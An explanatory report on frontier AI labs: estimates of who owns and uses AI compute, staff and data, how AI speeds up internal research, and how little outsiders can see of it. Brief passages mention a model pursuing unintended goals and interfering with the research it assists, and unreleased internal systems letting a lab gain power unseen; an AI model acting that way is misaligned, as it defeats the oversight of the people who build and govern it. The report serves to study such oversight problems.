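# The concentration of frontier AI development and how far outsiders can track AI-accelerated research

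## Frontier labs, AI-accelerated research and the people watching from outside

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The group includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (which some reports now call SpaceXAI) and a few others. Their work depends on compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models, and a few companies hold a large share of it. Because these companies own different kinds of chips, analysts often convert the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would deliver the same performance.

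AI research is all the work of making better AI models, from ideas and code to experiments and training runs. The computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than a person would cause an "intelligence explosion". For most of the time since then, people did all AI research themselves.

Frontier labs now hand a growing part of AI research to their own models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that by November 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models and their risks, had concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could assess this because Anthropic gave it access that most people who want to know how fast AI is advancing don't have.

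### One turn of the research cycle

There is no settled account of what AI research consists of. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, found little data on the question. It uses a rough division of labour in which research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas should get compute, while research engineers write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. In practice the two jobs overlap, and a single improvement involves both.

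A research project starts with an idea, for instance that a model will learn mathematics better if its training data come in a different order. People still choose most of the ideas to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges that the company's Claude models remain well behind skilled staff at deciding which goals to pursue. The models can do more once someone has set the goal. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. Humans had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

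The next step is to turn the idea into code, and AI systems now write most of it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Human reviewers used to keep up with the volume of code, but they have become a bottleneck.

Researchers then test the change, usually on a small scale, by training one small model with it and another without it and comparing the two. AI systems do well at this kind of work when the target is fixed in advance. With every new release, Anthropic gives Claude some code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The exercise resembles a small version of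 a real research loop, except that Claude doesn't have to work out what to aim for.

If the change still looks good, the lab puts it into a large training run, which can occupy a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Managers decide whether to commit that compute, while AI systems help prepare the material and keep the run going. One lab employee at the 2025 workshop described using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns a score. This was far more than he could have built by hand. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the fault to one obscure debugging flag. Anthropic estimates the same work would take a person two to three days.

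Evaluation is the last step of the cycle. Staff run the new model on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring), test it for dangerous abilities and try it in their own work. Language models grade much of the output, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", and people decide which results to believe. The researchers then use the new model in the next cycle, which gives them better help than they had in the last one.

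Nearly all of this detail comes from the labs or from people who work in them. The workshop anecdotes are more than a year old and concern much weaker models, so they probably understate what AI systems do now. Anthropic chose its own examples and probably favored the more impressive ones.

### Automation, uplift and acceleration

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss AI-accelerated research. Automation is the share of AI research work that AI systems do. Uplift is the factor by which AI tools increase a researcher's or engineer's output. Acceleration is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause.

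A hypothetical lab takes ten weeks to complete one research cycle. The engineer's own work takes two of those weeks, and the other eight are spent waiting for experiments and training runs to finish and working out what the results mean. The lab then adopts a model that writes 80% of the code. The engineer still has to explain what she wants and check and repair the model's code, so she works twice as fast as before. Her two weeks shrink to one, and the cycle shrinks to nine. If each cycle improves the lab's models by as much as it used to, capabilities now grow 10/9 times as fast, or about 11% faster.

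So AI systems write most of the code, the uplift is 2, and the acceleration is 1.1. (Automation in the full sense is well below 80%, since code is only a part of research.) The arithmetic is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that both Anthropic and Toner and colleagues apply to research. If a fraction *p* of the total time speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole process speeds up by

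1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 2, this gives 1.11. Even if the engineer's work took no time, the result could not pass 1.25, because the eight weeks would remain.

A real lab might not behave like this one. The engineer might spend her spare week choosing better experiments, or the model might find ways to run the same experiments on less compute, and the eight weeks would then shrink too. Acceleration can also rise without any help from AI, for example because the company hired more people or started buying chips at a faster rate. So a figure for one of the three quantities can't be used as an estimate of another. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR, discussing informal polls in which Anthropic's staff had estimated their own gains, distinguished a gain for one person from an acceleration of the whole company.

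*Four views of AI automation*, an online essay, similarly sorts the evidence into four levels: what a model does on its own, how productive a researcher is, how fast a lab moves, and what happens in the economy. The author considers the lab the level that matters, because a lab knows its own bottlenecks and can move people and compute to relieve them. At the time of writing, the author knew of no public studies at that level.

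### What the two common yardsticks measure

Judging whether AI progress is accelerating requires a scale for measuring capability. A single benchmark makes a poor scale because once models score close to 100%, it no longer separates a good model from a better one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. This is possible because some models have taken more than one of the benchmarks. If researchers have run models A and B on an easy test, and B and C on a hard one, they can place all three on a common scale, although nobody compared A with C directly.

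A point on the index has no everyday meaning, so it is more useful to track how fast scores rise. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives a hypothetical example in which scores that used to rise by 15 points a year now rise by 30, so the rate has doubled. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released.

METR's time horizon has a more tangible unit, the time a skilled human takes to do a task. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times people with the right skills on a range of tasks, then runs models on the same tasks. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer, and METR finds the length at which they succeed half the time. The original study needed tasks easy enough for models from 2019 and hard enough for those from 2025. According to Second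 Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the tasks ranged from 66 fragments of software work lasting 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours.

A model with a five-hour horizon will fail half of five-hour jobs, so nobody can safely leave it alone with one. The five hours also does not refer to how long the model works. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In late 2025, on the tasks METR then used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

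Both measures are based mostly on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer. Much of what researchers do is "messy" work, with vague instructions and other people to deal with, which Toner and colleagues point out is badly underrepresented in AI testing.

### Models in use before release

Outsiders can apply these yardsticks only to models they can access, and they often can't access the best ones. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before or without public release. A lab's researchers can start using a model as soon as it is useful, but selling it also requires testing for misuse, building safeguards and having enough chips to serve customers. Toner and colleagues note that if a model speeds up research, the company gains an advantage by keeping it from rivals for longer.

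AI models can remain unreleased for months after training ends. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR learned of three recent Anthropic models that the company had not released by early November 2026. The oldest had finished training in July, and the other two finished between August and October.

If the delay stays the same while progress speeds up, the gap in capability still widens. A four-month lead produces twice as large a gap when models improve twice as fast.

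METR had already objected to the usual timing of safety tests in January 2025. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger the buyer, such as cars or toys. A powerful model can do harm before it is released, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals its makers did not intend and interfere with the research it is helping with. Testing just before release comes too late to prevent any of these, so METR wanted labs to test a model before staff began using it widely, at the latest.

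### Why the pace matters

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks grow. That speed therefore also determines how long everyone else has to respond. Engineers need time to build safeguards and legislators need time to write laws, and neither job gets faster just because AI development does. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and bring into force, and the pace of progress doubles, the models will change as much in those two years as they would once have changed in four.

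Outside testers also have trouble keeping up with new models. METR worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and Anthropic finished training two more models over roughly the same period.

Toner and colleagues also worry that as AI systems do more of the research, people will follow less of it closely. The staff who would have to notice a problem may then understand their own project less well, just when they have less time to look for one.

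### Who can see what

The public sees what companies choose to publish or sell. Anyone can try a released model, read its announcement and look up its test scores. Some labs also publish risk reports on the dangers of their own models, but the evidence behind them may stay inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* observes that Anthropic's February 2026 report, which gave readers summaries of its evidence, relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey.

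Independent researchers can do much more with the same models, because they can design their own tests and repeat them on each new release. They have the most freedom with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They can also look for the effects of AI in public records. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, writing for METR, examined how often people had reported new discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms, to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such work doesn't need a lab's permission, but it misses any discovery that a lab keeps to itself.

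Some outside evaluators get access to a lab's non-public information on terms they negotiate with the lab. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In return, Anthropic could strike non-public information from what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers of that assessment are in a much weaker position than METR. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though labs give it access and free use of their models. An embedded evaluator, meaning an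 outside assessor with continuing access inside a lab close to that of an employee, would go further than a visiting one. Anthropic has promised to admit some embedded evaluators, and McCandlish described METR's review as separate from that promise.

Unlike the other three, regulators may be able to compel an answer. Their power to do so depends on what the law requires companies to disclose, and Toner and colleagues found in January 2026 that the first transparency laws for frontier AI did not focus on signs of research automation. ETV Bharat reported that the Trump administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety. Some public bodies instead draw on outside experts such as METR, which is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Even so, McCandlish counted policymakers among those who struggle to judge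 the rate of progress clearly, since most of the research happens inside the labs.

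## Outside estimates of who holds compute, staff and data

Compute is easier to estimate from outside than anything else a frontier lab needs. Chips are expensive and use a lot of power, so they show up in company accounts, electricity figures and satellite images. Epoch AI, the organisation behind the capabilities index, has used this material to build one public dataset on who owns AI chips and another on who uses them. The two datasets describe the industry differently because OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use.

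### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the reported revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (which supplies Google's own chips, called TPUs) to estimate how many chips they delivered. It then divides the chips among buyers using analysts' estimates, press reports of large purchases and the vendors' comments to investors. Epoch converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its peak rate of 8-bit operations with the H100's. A million TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

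Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because they run data centres on a very large scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Google first among the five.

The figure includes chips that nobody has switched on yet, because vendors book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. It leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch also relies on the public part of commercial analysts' work, and warns readers not to treat its estimates as a substitute for the paid research.

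When a lab rents chips, the dataset assigns them to the cloud company. Epoch AI's list of the largest data centres, for example, names SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 in Memphis and Anthropic as its user. Amazon and Google also invest in Anthropic, and both of them, along with Microsoft, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The ownership figure therefore measures who controls the supply of compute, and gives little indication of who is doing AI research with it.

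### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the compute available to five American labs for research, training and inference (running a finished model for its users), whoever owns the chips. The labs rarely disclose how many chips they have, so Epoch infers the number from other evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates for December 2025:

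| Lab | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, times a partly guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, times a partly guessed share |
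| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres in Memphis |

The OpenAI estimate is among the firmest. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power to chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt runs roughly 690 of them. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so a megawatt of them equals about 1,210 H100s. Because newer chips do more work per watt, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled each year while its power tripled.

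Epoch checked the estimate of OpenAI's compute from power data against the company's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025. Dividing the bill by typical rental prices gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power data. The two estimates were further apart for 2024, at about 506,000 from the cloud bill and 384,000 from the power data.

For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making a competitor look small. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or may pay less per chip. The 1.4-gigawatt figure has some independent support. Epoch estimates that one Amazon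 campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch assumes 69% were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running compute, which is 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Meta divides its chips between its AI lab and its recommendation systems for posts and advertising, and Epoch calls its estimate of that split "vibe-sy".

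The order of the top two labs is uncertain. Although the estimated ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap, Epoch is more confident that Anthropic had less compute, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

Turning these numbers into shares also requires a world total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) starts from sales of about 20 million H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running at that point, and OpenAI's share was 11%. If they take six months, about 12 million were running, and its share was 15%. Epoch concluded that the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

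The September medians are consistent with that. They add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. If a longer delay reduced the 16 million to 12 million, they would make up 51%, but the same delay would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which start from chip purchases, so the share would be a little under half.

Epoch's figures for use stop at December 2025, but there are newer figures for spending. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October 2026. According to Hindustan Times, it reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* adds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter alone. It estimates that compute spending is growing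 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

Anthropic has also rented all of Colossus 1 since May, and SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 more chips to Google from October. Epoch AI estimated that by the middle of the year SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for itself, far more than it had in December. Anthropic has probably narrowed the gap with OpenAI, but the spending figures can't be converted precisely into chip counts because prices differ between contracts and rose during 2026.

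### How long the labs' share can grow

If a lab's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the world's by a factor *b*, the lab's share is multiplied by *a*/*b*. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's grew about 3x in 2025. At those rates, a lab's share grows by a third each year, so a lab that starts with 12% of the world's compute has 16% a year later.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI and Anthropic together, assuming they had a 20% share in May 2026. Growth in the world's compute may have slowed since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6x in a year. Epoch AI also found that new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. The second figure covers only additions, but if they keep growing at a steady rate, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. The table compares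 the two assumptions about world growth, with the labs growing at 4x in both.

| Years from the start | World grows 3x a year | World grows 2.6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100% |
| 5 | 84% | |
| 6 | over 100% | |

The labs' share cannot exceed 100%, so they would have to slow down within about 5.6 years of May 2026 in the first case (around the end of 2031) and 3.7 years in the second (early 2030). The slowdown would come earlier than that, because Google and Meta are unlikely to hand over the chips that run their advertising. After that, the labs could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

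Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch calculates that sustaining 4x annual growth in compute from there would require investment in chips and data centres to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper. Several more doublings from a trillion dollars would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

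Borrowing has not been the obstacle so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* examined Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, made when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected to the project, and lenders had agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

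The projection is an illustration and a poor forecast. The 4x rate comes from one company over two years. OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, and if that means 12, its power would grow 2.5x a year instead of 3x. The two growth rates also depend on each other, because the labs' orders are one reason chipmakers produce more. Still, the labs' share will probably rise for the next couple of years.

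### Research staff

Researchers have no standard unit of measure comparable to the H100 for compute, and public evidence on them is thin. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put revenue per employee in May 2026 at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $30 billion to nearly $45 billion that spring. Dividing those totals by $14 million suggests that Anthropic had between about 2,100 and 3,200 employees. This estimate is very rough and includes staff who are not researchers, such as salespeople and lawyers.

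Outsiders can also look at spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had $19 billion of research and development expenses in 2025, including about $8 billion for compute. The remaining $11 billion or so covered everything else, including researchers' pay and data. Few organisations could match the total, but it doesn't show how many researchers OpenAI employs.

Epoch AI also keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI. In one analysis, it found that sales was the largest hiring category at both companies, and that OpenAI had 21 open positions related to designing its own chips while Anthropic had none. Advertisements are useful for spotting changes of strategy, such as OpenAI's move into chip design. They are much worse for counting staff, because one advertisement may lead to several hires or none, and a team with 20 vacancies may already be large or may not exist yet.

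The evidence on researchers moving between labs consists mostly of individual cases. In 2025 Meta recruited heavily from its competitors and spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a data company. Mark Zuckerberg promised his new lab more compute per researcher than any other. If researchers choose employers partly for their compute, as he seems to have believed, then a company with more chips will tend to attract more researchers. But the case also suggests that a lead in staff is less secure than a lead in chips, because researchers can leave. A few famous hires don't show whether talent is becoming more concentrated overall, which would require counts of researchers joining and leaving each lab.

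### Data that only the labs hold

Outsiders know even less about private data. At best, they can look at how much of it a lab could collect.

The largest source of data is probably the record of how people use the models. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's users at around one billion. Anthropic has fewer, but Hindustan Times reports that nearly 12,000 organisations now spend at least $100,000 a year with it, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier. The newspaper also reports that many of Anthropic's business customers use Claude to write software. When a programmer corrects a model's code, the result is close to a training example. Outsiders do not know how much of this material the labs use for training, and contracts with business customers may forbid such use.

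Labs also pay specialists to write difficult problems and to grade models' answers. Outsiders can't separate that spending from broader categories such as OpenAI's $11 billion. Meta's $15 billion deal with a data company also included staff, so it doesn't show the price of the data alone.

The labs' own coding agents are a newer source of data. Epoch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in six months, which can hardly continue for long. The session records contain attempts at real AI research problems, including the errors and fixes, and other companies have no way to collect the same records. They could be very valuable for training a model to do research, or they could be mostly repetitive, and the dollar value of the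 usage does not show which.

A few companies plausibly hold most of the important data, because they have the most customers and the heaviest internal use of agents, but nobody has measured this.

### Evidence against strong concentration

Several facts suggest that AI development isn't confined to a few labs. More than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five largest labs at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks much of that compute goes to smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Microsoft and Amazon also have their own AI labs, but Epoch doesn't know how large they are. None of the five largest labs dominates the others. The median estimate for OpenAI is 28% of the five labs' combined compute, and for SpaceXAI it is 10%.

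Some of this outside compute belongs to companies that have their own AI labs. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and their AI labs use only about half of that. If Google gave DeepMind all the chips it has running, DeepMind's compute would roughly double without Google buying any more. Google is unlikely to do this because it would have to give up cloud customers and advertising revenue, but it could give DeepMind some of those chips.

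Chinese developers are harder to judge. Epoch AI's data on chip use don't yet cover them, although Epoch considers the leading ones globally competitive. The ownership data have a category for Chinese companies, but it excludes smuggled chips, and these companies can also rent compute abroad. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although mismatches in trade records can have other causes.

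The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Revenue probably understates how much people use the Chinese models, because many are open-weight, so anyone can run them without paying the developer.

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence against concentration. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Someone with enough chips can therefore download, study and adapt a model that is only slightly out of date. The gap should be much larger if a few labs had capabilities that nobody else could approach.

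The gap between open-weight and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025, and it varied by skill. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind in October 2026. The comparison covers only closed models that outsiders can test. If a lab has been using a better model internally for four months, an open-weight developer four months behind the released models is about eight months behind the lab.

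The evidence suggests that frontier AI development is moderately concentrated. A few companies hold a large and probably growing share of the compute, and their releases are some months ahead of others'. Other organisations also have plenty of compute and can follow them fairly closely.

### How much compute goes to research

The speed of a lab's AI research depends less on its total compute than on how much of that compute researchers can use for experiments. The hypothetical lab described earlier spent most of its ten-week cycle waiting for experiments and training runs, and more chips for serving customers would not have shortened that wait.

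Few public figures show how AI companies divide their compute between research and development (R&D) and inference. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Its estimate for Anthropic relies on press reports of the company's finances. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, which Epoch takes to mean all R&D compute. It reportedly had revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, so running models for customers would have cost the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. On these figures, about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending went to R&D and 40% to inference.

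Applying these shares to the chip estimates gives OpenAI a smaller lead over Anthropic in research and development compute than in total compute. OpenAI had about 46% more compute in total. If half of OpenAI's compute and 60% of Anthropic's went to research and development, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents for that purpose and Anthropic about 710,000, a lead of 22%. This is only a rough guide, because the shares reflect spending over a year while the chip estimates are for the end of that year.

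Outsiders can see even less of how a lab divides its compute between large training runs and experiments. Epoch estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its research and development compute for research and experiments, and a smaller part for the final training runs of the models it released. OpenAI may have changed this split since, and could change it again in a week without any outsider noticing. If a lab with 1.2 million H100-equivalents moved a tenth of them from customers to experiments, its researchers would gain 120,000 while its total, its power use and its cloud bill stayed the same. Only the lab's own records would show the change, which is one argument for making labs report how they use compute.

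AI agents make it harder to separate inference from research, because when a lab's researchers run thousands of coding agents, the chips are doing inference for research purposes. The H100-equivalent is also a poor measure of how many agents a lab can run. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in the same year that compute capacity grew 2.6x, since newer chips are better at this work than their peak speeds suggest. Two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore have very different amounts of AI labour working on their next models.

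## Theoretical arguments about concentration, speed and visibility

People outside a lab can estimate how many chips it has, but not how much AI labour it puts into its next models. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that labs will use their best systems internally before anyone else gets them, that those systems will speed up research on their successors, and that outsiders will see neither the systems nor the speed. The report warns that a company, or a few people inside one, could then gain enormous power before any government noticed. This conclusion depends on all three claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

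### Labs use their best systems first

Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had only a few examples of delayed releases. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, a speech system, more than a year before the public could use it. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that by May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. Companies don't always delay for the same reason. OpenAI used the early Voice Engine for safety research, which has little to do with getting ahead of competitors.

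The three unreleased models that METR learned of at Anthropic in 2026 are much better evidence. They show that, at Anthropic at least, the best systems are available inside the company before they are released.

Stix and colleagues went further and predicted that labs would keep more and more of their best systems to themselves, perhaps for good. AI researchers are a lab's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a system that could do their work might be worth more to the lab than customers would pay for it. Several companies are also racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people, and each has a reason to keep its best tools from competitors.

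The largest labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, still sell access to their models, and the revenue helps pay for the chips their research needs. A lab that stopped releasing models would lose customers to its competitors and have less money for chips. Labs therefore seem more likely to delay releases by some months than to keep models secret permanently, unless investors are willing to fund years of research without a product. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, is trying to operate on such funding.

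### Those systems speed up research

In 2025 this claim was mostly a forecast. Stix and colleagues cited tests in which AI systems did some research tasks faster than people, and predictions by the heads of AI companies, who benefit if investors believe such predictions.

They also considered a hypothetical lab whose AI systems speed up improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level of capability. By one estimate, efficiency improves 3x a year. If the lab's AI systems raised that to 9x a year, efficiency would improve 3x (the square root of 9) in six months, so the lab would make a year's progress in that time.

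This doubles the rate of progress, although Stix and colleagues describe it as tripling. Each tripling of efficiency adds roughly the same number of points to a model's ECI score, and the lab now triples its efficiency twice a year instead of once.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in late 2026. This matches the example, although METR measured overall capability and the example concerns only efficiency. Evidence from one company now supports the claim that AI speeds up research inside labs. But the most alarming outcomes also require the speed-up to keep growing as each model helps to build the next, and a single doubling is weak evidence for that.

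### Outsiders can't see it

Stix and colleagues argued that a lab could achieve an intelligence explosion almost entirely through better software, so anyone watching for new data centres would get no warning. This assumes that better software doesn't require many more experiments. If it does, the lab has to buy more chips, which outsiders can partly see, or use chips that were serving its customers, a change outsiders probably can't see.

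Outsiders can also learn about a lab's pace from its released models, but only after a delay. Suppose a lab's best model gains 15 ECI points a year, and each model reaches the public four months after the lab starts using it. The best public model is then 5 points behind the lab's best internal model. If the internal pace doubles to 30 points a year and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 10 points, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

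The gap grows from 5 to 10 in four months. In the table, zero is the score of the lab's best internal model on the day the pace doubles.

| Months since the pace doubled | Best internal model | Best released model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

With a constant delay, the released models keep improving at the old rate for the first four months, and outsiders have no sign that anything has changed. After that, the released models start improving faster too. Outsiders would probably need several more releases to be sure that the lab had accelerated, because models come out irregularly and test scores are noisy.

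A growing delay could hide the faster pace for much longer. Suppose the lab doubles its pace but also lengthens the delay before release by half a month every month. The released models then improve at 30 × (1 − 0.5) = 15 points a year, as before. If the delay was four months at the start, a year later it is ten months and the gap is 25 points. Outsiders couldn't distinguish this lab from one whose pace never changed using the release record alone, but they could if they knew when the lab finished training each model.

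The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), sees a similar pattern in Anthropic's record. He thinks the internal models' scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Public models alone would leave that possibility open. The scores cover a short period, so they are better evidence that progress sped up than of how long the faster pace will last.

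Outsiders learned about the acceleration at Anthropic because the company let METR in. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, which at least told readers that important evidence was missing. The claim that outsiders can't see such acceleration is too strong, but a weaker version holds up well: they can see a lab's current pace only if the lab agrees to show it.

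### Why faster coding may change little

Even inside a lab, a large improvement in one task can mean a small one in research as a whole. Amdahl's law, the bottleneck formula from the example of the ten-week research cycle, shows how the result varies. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 2x faster | 4x faster | 10x faster | Instant |
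|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

If coding is a fifth of the work, making it ten times faster speeds up the project by only 22%. If AI makes the tasks it helps with four times faster, it must help with two-thirds of the work to double the overall pace. If it helps with less than half, no speed-up of those tasks can double the pace. Kwa (2026) therefore warns that producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. Kwa estimates from Anthropic's code output that coding agents more than double what a researcher gets done.

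The share *p* has to describe the work before the AI tools arrived. If coding took half the time and then became ten times faster, it would now take about 9% of the new total. Someone who measured it at that point might conclude that coding had always been a small part of the work.

Researchers might also use the time they save to choose better experiments, like the engineer in the earlier example, or lose it to checking large amounts of AI-written code. So the table is a useful first estimate, but a real lab's figures could be higher or lower.

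### When acceleration would feed itself

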